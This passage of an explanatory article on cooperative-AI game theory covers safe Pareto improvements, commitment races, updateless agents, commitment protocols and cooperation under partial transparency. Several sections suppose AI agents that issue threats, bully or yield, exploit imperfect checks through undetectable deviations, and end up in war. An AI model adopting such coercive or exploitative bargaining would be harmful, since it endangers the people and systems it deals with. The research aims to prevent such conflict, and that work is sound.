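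DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation guarantees players no more than this minimum when they can hold particular beliefs about each other's proposals. For example, Aliceland may be almost certain that Bobbesia will propose her favourite outcome as the replacement for war. Her best plan is then to propose it too and hold out for it. Bobbesia may be equally confident that Aliceland will propose his favourite.

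### Lists of acceptable outcomes

To reach this minimum without matching proposals, each program in Algorithm 2 lists the outcomes it would accept in place of the default, all at least as good for both players. If the two lists overlap, a selection function chooses an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the default stands.

Suppose player 1 lists Slots 1 and 3. If player 2 lists Slots 2 and 3, they meet in Slot 3 and each get a payoff of 1. If player 2 lists all three slots, the overlap is Slots 1 and 3, and the selection function must choose Slot 1 because it is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Listing Slot 3 therefore protects player 1 against the stricter counterpart without giving up the payoff of 3 available with the more flexible one.

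The players still need to use the same selection function, but they have little reason to disagree about which one. They could reach the outcome they would get under one function by using another and cutting their lists down to that outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language.

A fixed list isn't always enough, though. Suppose player 1 lists only an unusual proposal: meet in Slot 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise not at all. This is worth 2.4 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2. Player 1 now considers adding Slot 3:

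| Player 2's list | Result if player 1 leaves out Slot 3 | Result if player 1 adds Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The unusual proposal and Slot 3 | 2.4, 0.8 | Possibly 1, 1 |
| Slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 may lose as much as 1.4 by adding Slot 3 against the counterpart who would accept the unusual proposal. Neither outcome is better for both players, so the selection function could choose either. Player 1 gains 1 by adding Slot 3 against the other counterpart. Player 1 would like to add it only against that second counterpart, so Algorithm 2 lets each program's list depend on how the other program draws up its own.

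### Theorem 3 and its second belief assumption

DiGiovanni and colleagues tailor the additions to the counterpart. Let a be the outcome the players would otherwise have reached. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 adds every outcome x for which

u₁(x) ≥ max(u₁(a), 1) and u₂(x) = max(u₂(a), 1).

Player 2's payoff rises to the Pareto meet minimum if it was below that level and otherwise stays the same, while player 1 never does worse than before. If the players would have failed to meet, player 1 adds Slots 1 and 3 and the lotteries between them. If they would have agreed on the unusual proposal, player 1 adds Slot 1 and the lotteries that pay player 1 at least 2.4, but not Slot 3.

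Theorem 3 applies to any subjective equilibrium in which somebody gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. It shows that if every player extends their list in this way, the result is still a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and everybody gets at least the minimum. For example, when the original outcome is a failed meeting, both extended lists contain Slot 3.

The theorem requires actions that vary continuously, so that the players always have a suitable outcome to add. It also requires a selection function that leaves no player worse off when they add outcomes at least as good for everyone as the one it would otherwise select.

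Its two assumptions about beliefs matter more. One repeats the no-punishment assumption for programs that use lists. The other is that extending a list won't be punished either. If player 1 adds outcomes, player 2's program may accept some of them too, but it never removes anything from its own list.

Given these assumptions, making the offer can't leave player 1 worse off. If player 2 accepts none of the additions, the overlap stays the same. If player 2 accepts some, the overlap gains only outcomes at least as good for both players as the one they would otherwise have reached, so the selection function can't choose anything worse for player 1.

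### Finnveden's objection

The paper predicted no punishment because, for any fixed list that player 2 chooses, the additions contain nothing that benefits player 2 at player 1's expense. But Finnveden noticed a weakness in the published construction. It makes these additions for any program that follows Algorithm 2, so player 2 can change what player 1 adds by choosing a different list.

Suppose player 1's original list contains only Slot 1. If player 2 accepts every slot, they meet in Slot 1, where player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 accepts only Slots 2 and 3, the original lists don't overlap, so player 1's program adds Slot 3 and both get 1. Refusing Slot 1 therefore leaves player 2's payoff unchanged but reduces player 1's by two thirds. Without the addition, player 2 would have lost the meeting by refusing.

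Even a small chance of a better deal then makes refusal attractive. Let t be the probability that player 1's original list also includes Slot 2, and suppose the selection function selects Slot 1 when both are available. Accepting everything earns player 2 a payoff of 1. Without the addition, refusing Slot 1 earns 3t on average, which is better only if t exceeds one third. With the addition, it earns 3t + (1 − t) = 1 + 2t on average, which is better for any positive t.

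Theorem 3 still follows from its assumptions, but Finnveden's objection removes much of the reason to believe that players won't respond to a more generous list by shortening their own. Proposition 2 doesn't depend on that belief, so players may still prefer to renegotiate, but the argument no longer guarantees them the Pareto meet minimum.

The proposed repair is to extend the list only for counterparts who don't punish the extension. A program that shortens its list because player 1 adds Slot 3 would then lose Slot 3 too and gain nothing. The authors consider this promising but aren't confident that it works, and they hope to write up a corrected version of the paper. In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld still cited the 2025 version. Macé and colleagues originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but since July 2026 their post has called them "arguably strong".

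If a repair worked, it could detect that a program treats player 1 more harshly because of the extension, but not that player 2 chose a program that refuses Slot 1 to everyone because player 2 expected such extensions to be common.

### Foreknowledge independence

Foreknowledge independence is meant to exclude that kind of anticipation. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known, before setting them, that its counterpart would refuse the safe Pareto improvement. Participation independence concerns what the agent would have demanded if the counterpart had in fact refused.

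DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart wouldn't. With the payoffs used here, Rose would behave this way if she thought Bill would accept a demand of 60 with probability 0.85 and felt sure that he would offer a fallback worth 0. If she is right about the 0.85, the averages are:

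| Situation | Rose's demand | Rose's average | Bill's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose expects a fallback and Bill offers one | 60 | 51 | 34 |
| Rose expects a fallback but Bill refuses | 60 | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| Rose knows in advance that Bill will refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Rose satisfies participation independence because she demands 60 whether Bill offers the fallback or unexpectedly refuses. But she violates foreknowledge independence, because she would have demanded 50 if she had known in advance that he would refuse.

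Bill can't test for foreknowledge independence by running Rose's program, because a Rose who had always thought she was due 60 could submit the same program. He would have to know how she chose it. If her method of choosing were a program he could read, he could rerun it after changing her expectation about him. DiGiovanni suggests, more speculatively, that advanced AI systems could condition their commitments on the beliefs and decision theory behind each other's commitments.

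### Whether to require it

Once Rose has submitted her program, Bill averages 34 if he takes part and 26.5 if he refuses, so he gains by taking part even though she has violated foreknowledge independence. According to DiGiovanni, when agents commit simultaneously, participation independence and the belief assumptions are enough for each agent to prefer a safe Pareto improvement. He finds the precise argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important.

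Bill can't discourage Rose by refusing fallbacks only to agents who raised their demands in anticipation, because their programs look like those of agents who would have demanded 60 anyway. Refusing everyone who demands 60 would deter some opportunists but cause more wars with the rest.

The case for the condition is stronger if we compare Bill's 34 with the 50 he would have received if Rose had never expected a fallback. The two players' combined payoff then averages 85 instead of 100. The improvement is safe relative to the programs they submitted, but Rose submitted a more aggressive program because she expected the improvement. If Bill refuses, the damage is greater, because there is now a 15% chance of a war that would not otherwise have happened.

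DiGiovanni's argument concerns this last case. If developers give an AI system the ability to use safe Pareto improvements, but keep its demands the same as if it couldn't rely on them, and other systems refuse to take part, the developers at least haven't made conflict with those systems more likely by changing their system's demands. Participation independence doesn't guarantee this, because the system may have raised its demands before it met anyone who refused.

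Bill can reasonably accept a fallback from a Rose who satisfies only participation independence, since refusing her would leave him worse off. Developers deciding whether to build such agents have more reason to care about foreknowledge independence, because their decision affects which demands the agents bring to the negotiation. They are also better able to ensure it, since they can influence how their own system sets its demands, though they may struggle to prove this to others.

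It could still require planning far ahead. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry about someone who will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years and already knows the system will have a surrogate goal to absorb threats. Because they expect this protection, that person may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the system.

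## Commitments made before they can be checked

Outside a program game, agents may commit at different times and learn about each other's commitments late. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit to that demand before either sees the other's commitment.

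Suppose Bill and Rose are again dividing a pie worth 100, and war would leave each with −50. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or wait. An agent who waits and then learns that the other has locked in 60 accepts the remaining 40. If both wait, they split the pie evenly.

| | Rose locks in 60 | Rose waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill locks in 60** | −50, −50 | 60, 40 |
| **Bill waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

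If Bill thinks Rose will lock in her demand with probability p, locking in is worth 60 − 110p to him and waiting is worth 50 − 10p, so he locks in if p is below 10%. Rose faces the same choice. If each is 95% sure that the other will wait, both lock in demands for 60 and they go to war. Without the delay, the slower of the two would have seen the other's commitment and settled for 40.

### A promise to back down

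Conditional commitments do not always remove the incentive to make a firm demand. Bill could commit to demand 60 unless he verifies that Rose has made an incompatible commitment, in which case he accepts 40. Suppose Rose can make the same promise, and that they split the pie evenly if both do. The payoffs are then the same as in the table, with "waits" replaced by "promises to back down". Each still does better with a firm demand if the other is likely enough to promise to back down.

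If Rose can verify Bill's promise, she can lock in a demand for 60, knowing that he will accept 40. DiGiovanni points out that agents may foresee this and stick to unconditional demands. If Bill has promised to accept whatever is left, Rose can even demand 99. He could refuse to go below 40, but then she would know to demand 60.

Bill would lose nothing by making a promise that Rose can't verify, and it would save him from war if she turned out to be firm. But she may guess that he made the promise, because it would be sensible to do so.

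### The race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted online in 2019, describes the general difficulty for agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. Concern for reputation can restrain them, since giving in to one threat may invite more, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

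Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. "First" refers to what each agent knows when it chooses, not to clock time. If Bill can predict Rose's commitment, he may yield to it before she makes it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, even though both would choose better commitments if they thought longer.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have gained. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

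Two reasonable standards for dividing goods can conflict. Suppose Bill and Rose have 100 units to divide, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and Bill has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Bill 33⅓ and Rose 66⅔, because he could gain at most 50 and she could gain at most 100. If Bill insists on his Nash share and Rose on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they demand 116⅔ units in total, and each thinks the other is the bully.

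Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not see such disasters coming, because the race pushes them to commit while they are still less wise than they will later become. He is not certain that the problem is serious, but in 2020 he added a note ranking it among the most important things to think about. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also mentions commitment races as a danger of giving AI agents the power to commit, although that power could help them trust each other. Because a commitment is credible only if nobody can undo it, people who want credibility have an incentive to hand more decisions to AI agents.

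### When checking weakens the checker

In a commitment race, being able to check the other side's commitment can be a disadvantage. If Rose knows that Bill will read her commitment before choosing his demand, she can lock in 60 and leave him with 40. If she knows he can't read it, she can't influence him by locking in 60. If she then expects him to demand 50, her best choice is to demand 50 too, and Bill gets 10 more than he would if he could check.

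In Chicken, too, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. This doesn't work on a blindfolded opponent, but that opponent also can't swerve in response if the wheel really is gone.

A program can read its counterpart without this handicap if its author has already fixed how it will respond. Bill might submit a program that demands 50 whatever it reads. If Rose sees this program before she commits, she does best to demand 50 too. But if she has already committed to demanding 60, they go to war. Bill's program can verify her demand, but too late to deter her from making it.

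This is a problem for safe Pareto improvements that depend on detailed checks. To tell whether Rose has raised her demand because of his offer, Bill has to learn a lot about how her commitment responds to his. If he can still choose his own demand, what he learns may also give him a reason to yield.

### Responding only to coarse facts

An agent worried about exploitation might deliberately ignore the details of its counterpart's program. DiGiovanni suggests agents could base their demands on coarse facts, such as whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

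Suppose Rose has no interest in renegotiating but meets counterparts who use safe Pareto improvements. Some always accept a demand of 80. Others, like Bill, accept it with probability 0.7 and otherwise go to war, because they offer a fallback only to participants. If Rose reads their programs in full, she demands 80 from the first group and 50 from the second, because demanding 80 from the second would earn her only 41 on average.

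She could instead commit to a coarse rule: demand 80 from everyone who uses safe Pareto improvements and 50 from everyone else. Her counterparts would then receive these average payoffs:

| Counterpart | Rose reads the whole program | Rose checks only for safe Pareto improvements |
|---|---|---|
| User who always accepts 80 | 20 | 20 |
| User who accepts 80 with probability 0.7 | 50 | −1 |
| Non-user who accepts 80 with probability 0.7 | 50 | 50 |

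A user gains 30 by being firm when Rose reads everything, but loses 21 by being firm under the coarse rule. So users who know about the rule and can't escape it do better by accepting 80, as Rose wants. Even if she can't influence them, she earns more from users by demanding 80 from all of them than by demanding 50, as long as more than 9/39 of them (about 23%) always accept.

The fine-grained conditions in Bill's program don't protect him. His program may establish that Rose would have demanded only 50 from a non-user, and withhold the fallback for that reason, but she never wanted it. Her rule also violates the no-punishment assumption behind the renegotiation results, because she treats his program worse than she would treat its bare default. His simplest defence is to stop using safe Pareto improvements, but then neither side benefits from them.

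The rule earns Rose an average of 41 against someone like Bill, whereas reading the whole program would have earned her 50. It works best against users who give in easily or who expect her to stick to it. DiGiovanni treats coarse conditioning as an objection that still needs study, and hasn't shown how common it would be.

### Choosing a policy before learning

An agent might avoid the race by choosing its whole policy before learning anything. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps following the policy that looked best from its initial beliefs. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after the coin lands heads, when paying only loses it $100.

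An updateless Bill could read Rose's commitment without feeling pressure to yield, because he would already have decided whether it should affect his demand. Martín Soto, whom DiGiovanni cites on the danger of using detailed information, argues that this only moves the problem to an earlier decision. Bill must decide in advance which facts his demand will depend on, and the best choice depends on what he believes then.

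Suppose Bill can either hold out for 60 whatever he learns or yield to a firm demand for 60. He thinks that Rose will study his policy and adapt to it with probability r, and that otherwise she has already locked in 60. If he yields, she takes 60 in both cases and he gets 40. Holding out earns him

60r − 50(1 − r),

which is more than 40 if r is above 9/11, or about 82%. If Bill and Rose are each 90% sure that the other will adapt, both hold out and they go to war. Each has followed the best policy given their initial beliefs. When they discover their mistake, neither changes course, because they decided beforehand not to let such discoveries affect their demands.

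Bill can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would depend on what he had learned, so Rose could try to exploit it.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information and can respond to it whenever its policy is to do so. Soto agrees, but this doesn't determine which policy the agent should choose. Agents with different starting beliefs may still choose policies that clash.

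Another reply is that a sensible agent would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If Rose demands 60 and Bill accepts with probability 10/11, she averages

60 × 10/11 − 50 × 1/11 = 50,

which is no more than she would get by demanding half. Bill can accept slightly less often to remove any temptation. This is much better than always yielding or always fighting, since even a stubborn Rose ends up at war only about one time in eleven. But it requires Rose to know his policy before she commits, and it takes an even split as the standard of fairness. If Rose thinks she is due 60, she could use the same method to punish Bill for demanding 50.

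Soto's argument doesn't show that updateless agents will usually fight. They may avoid conflict because they find that most information is safe to act on, or because they begin with similar enough beliefs to coordinate. But being updateless doesn't guarantee either, and neither does being more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent may also face more intelligent opponents.

### A compulsory delay

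A proposal called the Boomerang protocol would give agents time to detect a clash before their commitments become binding. They would register commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment arrives. The system has three basic rules:

1. Every commitment remains provisional for a fixed period.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
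3. An agent can make this decision depend on the decision about another commitment only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

Sealing the decisions prevents a second race. Otherwise, Rose could gain an advantage by announcing immediately that she would never withdraw.

Suppose the provisional period is one minute. Rose registers a demand for 60, and Bill registers a demand for 60 a second later, before he has seen hers. Because his commitment becomes binding after hers, he can submit the decision "withdraw if Rose keeps her commitment". If she keeps it, she gets 60 and he gets 40, and if she withdraws, he gets 60. This is never worse for Bill than keeping his commitment whatever she does, which would lead to war if she kept hers. She can't see his sealed decision, so he can't use it to frighten her.

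A further rule lets the agent who registered first make their decision depend on a later commitment, if both sides agree, so the two can improve on a hasty result. In the proposal's version of Chicken, the driver who dares gets 10 and the one who swerves gets −20. The second driver can propose that both stop, and offer to admit that the first is braver and pay them 1. The first driver then gets 11 and the second gets −1.

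The protocol still rewards whoever registers first, so agents have a reason to rush at the start. Reputation can also undermine the protocol. If Rose thinks the probability that Bill will keep his demand regardless is above 2/11 (about 18%), she does better to withdraw hers and accept 40. Bill may therefore benefit from a reputation for recklessness. He could also announce his decision and have a trusted intermediary seal it with a secret code, so that nobody else could prove they knew it and cancel his commitment.

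The hardest part may be getting agents to use the system. It fails if they can make equally credible commitments elsewhere, and an agent that already has an advantage may prefer to do so.

### Whether agents need to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASI) would face no real pressure to commit quickly. An agent needs to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, but it can usually decide when to read it. It can therefore think carefully about what to demand and commit to it before reading.

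Two agents who do this may still demand more than the total between them, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the excess. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each penalty increases the other until both agents are left with 47%.

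Under the same rule, two demands for 60% leave each side with 20%, which is bad but far better than a war worth −50. Demanding 60% from an agent that demands 50% also backfires, leaving the greedier agent with 40% and the other with 30%. The scheme works only if agents can destroy resources in measured amounts and both sides use compatible penalties, which may not be possible in a real conflict.

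The post's author soon became less certain of the argument but still gave it a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Bill adds an exception to his policy and yields to an ultimatum if the agent who made it didn't know about the exception. This saves him from some fights and gives no one a reason to issue an ultimatum, because anyone who knew about the exception is excluded. But if agents like Bill adopt it, those who commit without thinking about how others will respond do better, and the race returns. An agent may also struggle to think carefully about its own commitment without predicting the other side's. The author now defends the narrower claim that graded penalties can stop a small clash from becoming a disaster.

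### Renegotiation when one side moves first

Renegotiation could also limit the damage from a race. If Bill and Rose both lock in 60 but share a fallback worth 0, each gets 0 instead of −50. But the fallback also makes locking in more attractive. Bill locks in only if he thinks the probability that Rose will do so is below 20%, compared with 10% without the fallback.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved their results for players who choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core of the argument doesn't seem to need this assumption. He adds that this needs a more precise check, because agents have different incentives when one can influence another by committing first.

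In the pie example, the outcome can depend heavily on who commits first. If Rose commits first and Bill sees her program before choosing his, she can demand 99 and he will accept the remaining 1, because war and a fallback worth 0 to him are both worse. Offering that fallback therefore doesn't reduce her share. If the fallback were worth 25 to him, he would refuse any demand above 75, so she would have a reason not to offer it. A first mover can safely offer a fallback that is no better for the other side than complete surrender, which is the level of the Pareto meet minimum.

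If Bill commits first, the result depends on how firm his default is. If his default is always to insist on 50, Rose has no reason to ask for more, because she would rather have 50 than a fallback worth 0. If his default is often to accept 80, she can take advantage of his offer by submitting a default of demanding 80 from everyone, as in the earlier example.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also note that a first mover's decision to renegotiate could signal private information. Suppose Bill moves first, and Rose, who thought he would accept 80 with probability 0.7, takes his offer as a sign that he fears war and raises her estimate to 0.8. Demanding 80 is then worth 54 to her even if she expects no fallback, so she stops demanding 50.

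These effects could make the timing of a safe Pareto improvement important. DiGiovanni warns that if agents have less reason to accept one after another agent has committed, those who wait too long may lose the option.

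## Cooperation when the other agent is only partly visible

So far, Bill's checks have been exact. If his program withholds a fallback from anyone who raised their demand because of it, the program catches every such case. Real checks would miss some, and the damage depends largely on whether the other side can predict the mistakes.

### Checks that sometimes fail

Suppose Bill and Rose are dividing the pie worth 100, war would leave each with −50, and Bill offers a fallback worth 0 to anyone who hasn't raised their demand because of it. Rose thinks he will accept a demand of 80 with probability 0.7. If his check catches a raised demand with probability c, demanding 80 earns her

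0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 × c = 56 − 15c

on average. Demanding half earns her 50, so she has no reason to raise her demand if c is at least 0.4. A check that misses 60% of raised demands still deters her.

Bill needs a better check the more confident Rose is that he will accept 80. If she thinks he will accept with probability 0.75, c has to be at least 0.8. Above a probability of about 0.77, no check deters her, because she would demand 80 even without a fallback.

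The check may also err in the opposite direction, leading Bill to withhold the fallback from a stubborn Rose, who would have demanded 80 anyway. If this happens with probability f, Bill averages 14 − 15f against her. Even when f is one half, he averages 6.5, compared with −1 if he never offered the fallback.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also survive random errors in what players see of each other. With the usual payoffs, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Suppose each player submits either always-defect or a conditional program. The conditional program sees the other program labeled "conditional" or "defector", and cooperates only if the label is "conditional". Each label is correct with probability a. Two conditional programs then earn an average of 1 + 2a each, and a player who switches to always-defect earns an average of 4 − 3a. Conditional cooperation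 is therefore an equilibrium if the labels are right at least 60% of the time. At 90%, a player facing a conditional program earns an average of 2.8 with the conditional program and 1.3 with always-defect.

These calculations assume that mistakes are random. A check that is accurate on average gives little protection against an agent who can pick the cases it gets wrong. If Rose knows which raised demands Bill's check will miss, she can make one of them and gain 6, as she would with no check. Similarly, a program that always defects but is labeled "conditional" 90% of the time would earn 3.7 against Bill's conditional program.

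### Beliefs instead of source code

Duclaux and colleagues study this problem in a general model of partial transparency, in which an agent learns something about the other's program but not all of it. The players choose from a finite set of programs that they both know. Bill's program receives a belief that assigns a probability to each program Rose might have submitted, but it doesn't receive the text of her program.

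A transparency map τ determines the belief about Rose's program that Bill's program receives. If Rose submits r, that belief is τ(r). When τ(r) always gives probability 1 to r, the model is an ordinary program game. When τ(r) is the same for every r, Bill's program receives no information about r, and the players might as well choose their actions directly.

Programs then need a rule for acting on a belief. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The adapted version works as follows:

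1. Take every program to which the belief gives a positive probability.
2. For each one, search for a proof that it would cooperate if it knew for certain that it faced the adapted DupocBot.
3. Add up the probabilities of the programs for which the search succeeds.
4. Cooperate if the total is at least α, the "caution parameter", and otherwise defect.

The second step checks the counterpart's counterfactual response to a different input. The real counterpart usually isn't certain whom it faces, because it too has only a belief to go on.

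Unlike the original, the adapted DupocBot may cooperate with a program that defects against it. Suppose the always-defect program produces a belief that assigns 85% probability to cooperative programs. If α is 0.8, the adapted DupocBot cooperates and gets nothing. It can also lose when the belief is accurate, because a program that would cooperate if it were certain may defect on the vaguer belief it receives.

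To see how to choose α, suppose the players can submit only the adapted DupocBot or always-defect, and every belief assigns probability a to the program the counterpart submitted and 1 − a to the other one, where a is above one half. Two adapted DupocBots cooperate if α is at most a, and they defect against always-defect if α is above 1 − a. If a is 0.6, α has to be above 0.4 and at most 0.6. With a lower α, the program would cooperate with always-defect, and with a higher α, it would defect against its own copy.

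### Changes that nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues also identify a condition under which no rule for using beliefs can help. Rose has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action she might prefer, there is a replacement program that

- gives Bill's program exactly the same belief as the original did;
- takes the action she prefers when it receives that belief about Bill.

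If both players can deviate without being detected, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, leaving aside randomised choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

The proof is short. Suppose Bill submits b, Rose submits r, and both programs cooperate.

1. Rose can find a program r′ that produces the same belief as r, but defects on the belief it receives about b.
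2. If she submits r′, Bill's program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates.
3. Rose now gets 4 instead of 3, so b and r were not in equilibrium.

The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing only their own action. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium in fixed actions remains an equilibrium, as in ordinary program games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can hide changes. If Rose can, she defects in every equilibrium, by the argument above. Bill would get 0 by cooperating with her and can guarantee himself 1 by always defecting, so he defects too. This holds even if her program can read his in full.

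Bill's program therefore needs little information about Rose's, but that information has to change when her behaviour changes. Otherwise his program can't reward her for cooperating or punish her for defecting. In the pie example, if Rose can raise her demand without changing anything Bill's program observes, his check won't detect the increase.

Undetectable deviations require every group of programs that Bill cannot tell apart to contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, this is possible only if his program receives at most four different beliefs. With real software, Rose could write endless variants of a program, so a coarse description would give her many more ways to deviate undetected.

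The theorem has a gap when players randomise. The definition guarantees Rose a suitable replacement program for each belief separately, which is enough if Bill submits a single program. If he picks among several programs at random, her program may receive any of several beliefs, and she would need one replacement that behaves as she wants on all of them.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

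To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with their library of eight programs, all adapted to use the threshold rule. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1.

Each belief gave more probability to programs closer to the one the opponent had submitted, with distance measured in one of two ways. One measure counted the programs in the library that the two programs being compared would treat differently. The other compared the structure of their source code. A "temperature" setting controlled how strongly each belief favoured the closest programs.

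To compare the measures, Duclaux and colleagues defined a transparency level, between 0 and 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a hint drawn from the belief removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so at level 0.5 a hint removes an average of 1.5 bits. For 101 transparency levels and nine values of α, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

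The lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium rose with caution:

| Caution (α) | Beliefs from behaviour | Beliefs from code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At and above these levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural beliefs, where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. With α at 1, cooperation requires full transparency because any vaguer belief leaves some probability on always-defect.

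The figures in the table depend heavily on the threshold rule. Every program in the library produces a different belief, and above level 0 the opponent's real program is always the most probable one, so a program that looked up the most probable candidate would identify its opponent exactly, even at level 0.01. The information needed for cooperation is available at low levels, but the threshold rule doesn't use it. The players never have undetectable deviations above level 0, so the experiments don't test the theorem.

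They also rely on one answer to the open question of how long consistency proofs must be. If short proofs exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. But with more cautious programs it also appears in patches at low transparency, with gaps in between, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps. A more informative belief makes defection easier to detect, but it also changes every program's inputs and so may change what the programs do.

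### A noisy view of a commitment

An older result in economics suggests that even slight noise in observing a commitment removes its value. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) considers a leader who commits to an action and a follower who observes it, with a small chance of error, before responding.

Suppose Rose is a supplier who can work carefully or carelessly, and Bill then places a large or a small order. Rose's payoff comes first:

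| | Bill: large order | Bill: small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose: careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Rose: careless** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Rose saves 1 by working carelessly, whatever Bill orders. If he can see her work perfectly, he places a large order when it is careful and a small one when it isn't, so she works carefully and both get 3.

Now suppose Bill misjudges her work 1% of the time. If he is sure she has committed to careful work, he will attribute any sign of carelessness to his own error and place a large order anyway. But then Rose can be careless and get 4. If neither of them randomises, the only equilibrium is careless work and a small order, just as if Bill had seen nothing. Bagwell showed that this holds however small the chance of error is, as long as every action could produce every signal.

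In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring randomised choices. They proved that the game also has a randomised equilibrium, which is close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, Rose works carefully 99% of the time. Bill always places a large order after a good sign, and does so 49% of the time after a bad one. A bad sign is then equally likely to come from careless work or from his own error, so he has reason to take it seriously. Rose averages about 2.99 and Bill about 2.97. Van Damme and Hurkens also argued, using a theory of how players select among equilibria, that Rose and Bill would end up in this one.

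Bill observes a noisy report of what Rose, his supplier, actually did. The important counterfactual is how Bill would have responded if she had been careless. Rose works carefully only if he would have ordered less in that case, and the noise gives him a reason not to reduce his order.

Conditional programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma avoid this problem because defecting in response to a bad label does not directly reduce their owner's payoff. Bill, by contrast, loses 1 whenever he places a small order with a careful supplier. He could bind himself to order small after every bad sign. Rose would then earn 2.98 from careful work and 2.02 from careless work, so she would be careful and he would average 2.99. But this works only if Rose knows about his rule before she starts, so she must now be able to see his commitment.

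### A single score for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that two programs can cooperate even if each sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are.

Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program with a threshold. Each program receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and Bill and Rose get 3 each.

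If Bill lowers his threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1. His program now cooperates with probability 0.8 and Rose's with probability 0.9. He averages

3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9,

slightly less than before. He can't defect more often without making his program less like hers, which makes hers defect more as well. If he raises his threshold instead, he loses some of her cooperation and gains nothing.

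The players still need to agree on a threshold. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. At 0.5, for example, each program cooperates half the time and the players get an average payoff of 2. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, the programs always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax value can be sustained by some measure of difference. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if the players submit a particular pair of programs and 1 otherwise. This resembles the exact-copy program's text comparison, except that someone else does the comparing. With more natural measures that meet certain conditions, any equilibrium of a symmetric game like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players equal payoffs, unless another equilibrium is better for both.

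Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks, in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating is itself hard to learn. Each network scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks took turns learning the best response to each other from a random start, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26 over 26 runs. In other runs, each network was first trained to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. After this training, the networks cooperated almost fully. They lost some of that cooperation once they began learning against each other, but 26 of 28 pairs still reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 runs was −2.77.

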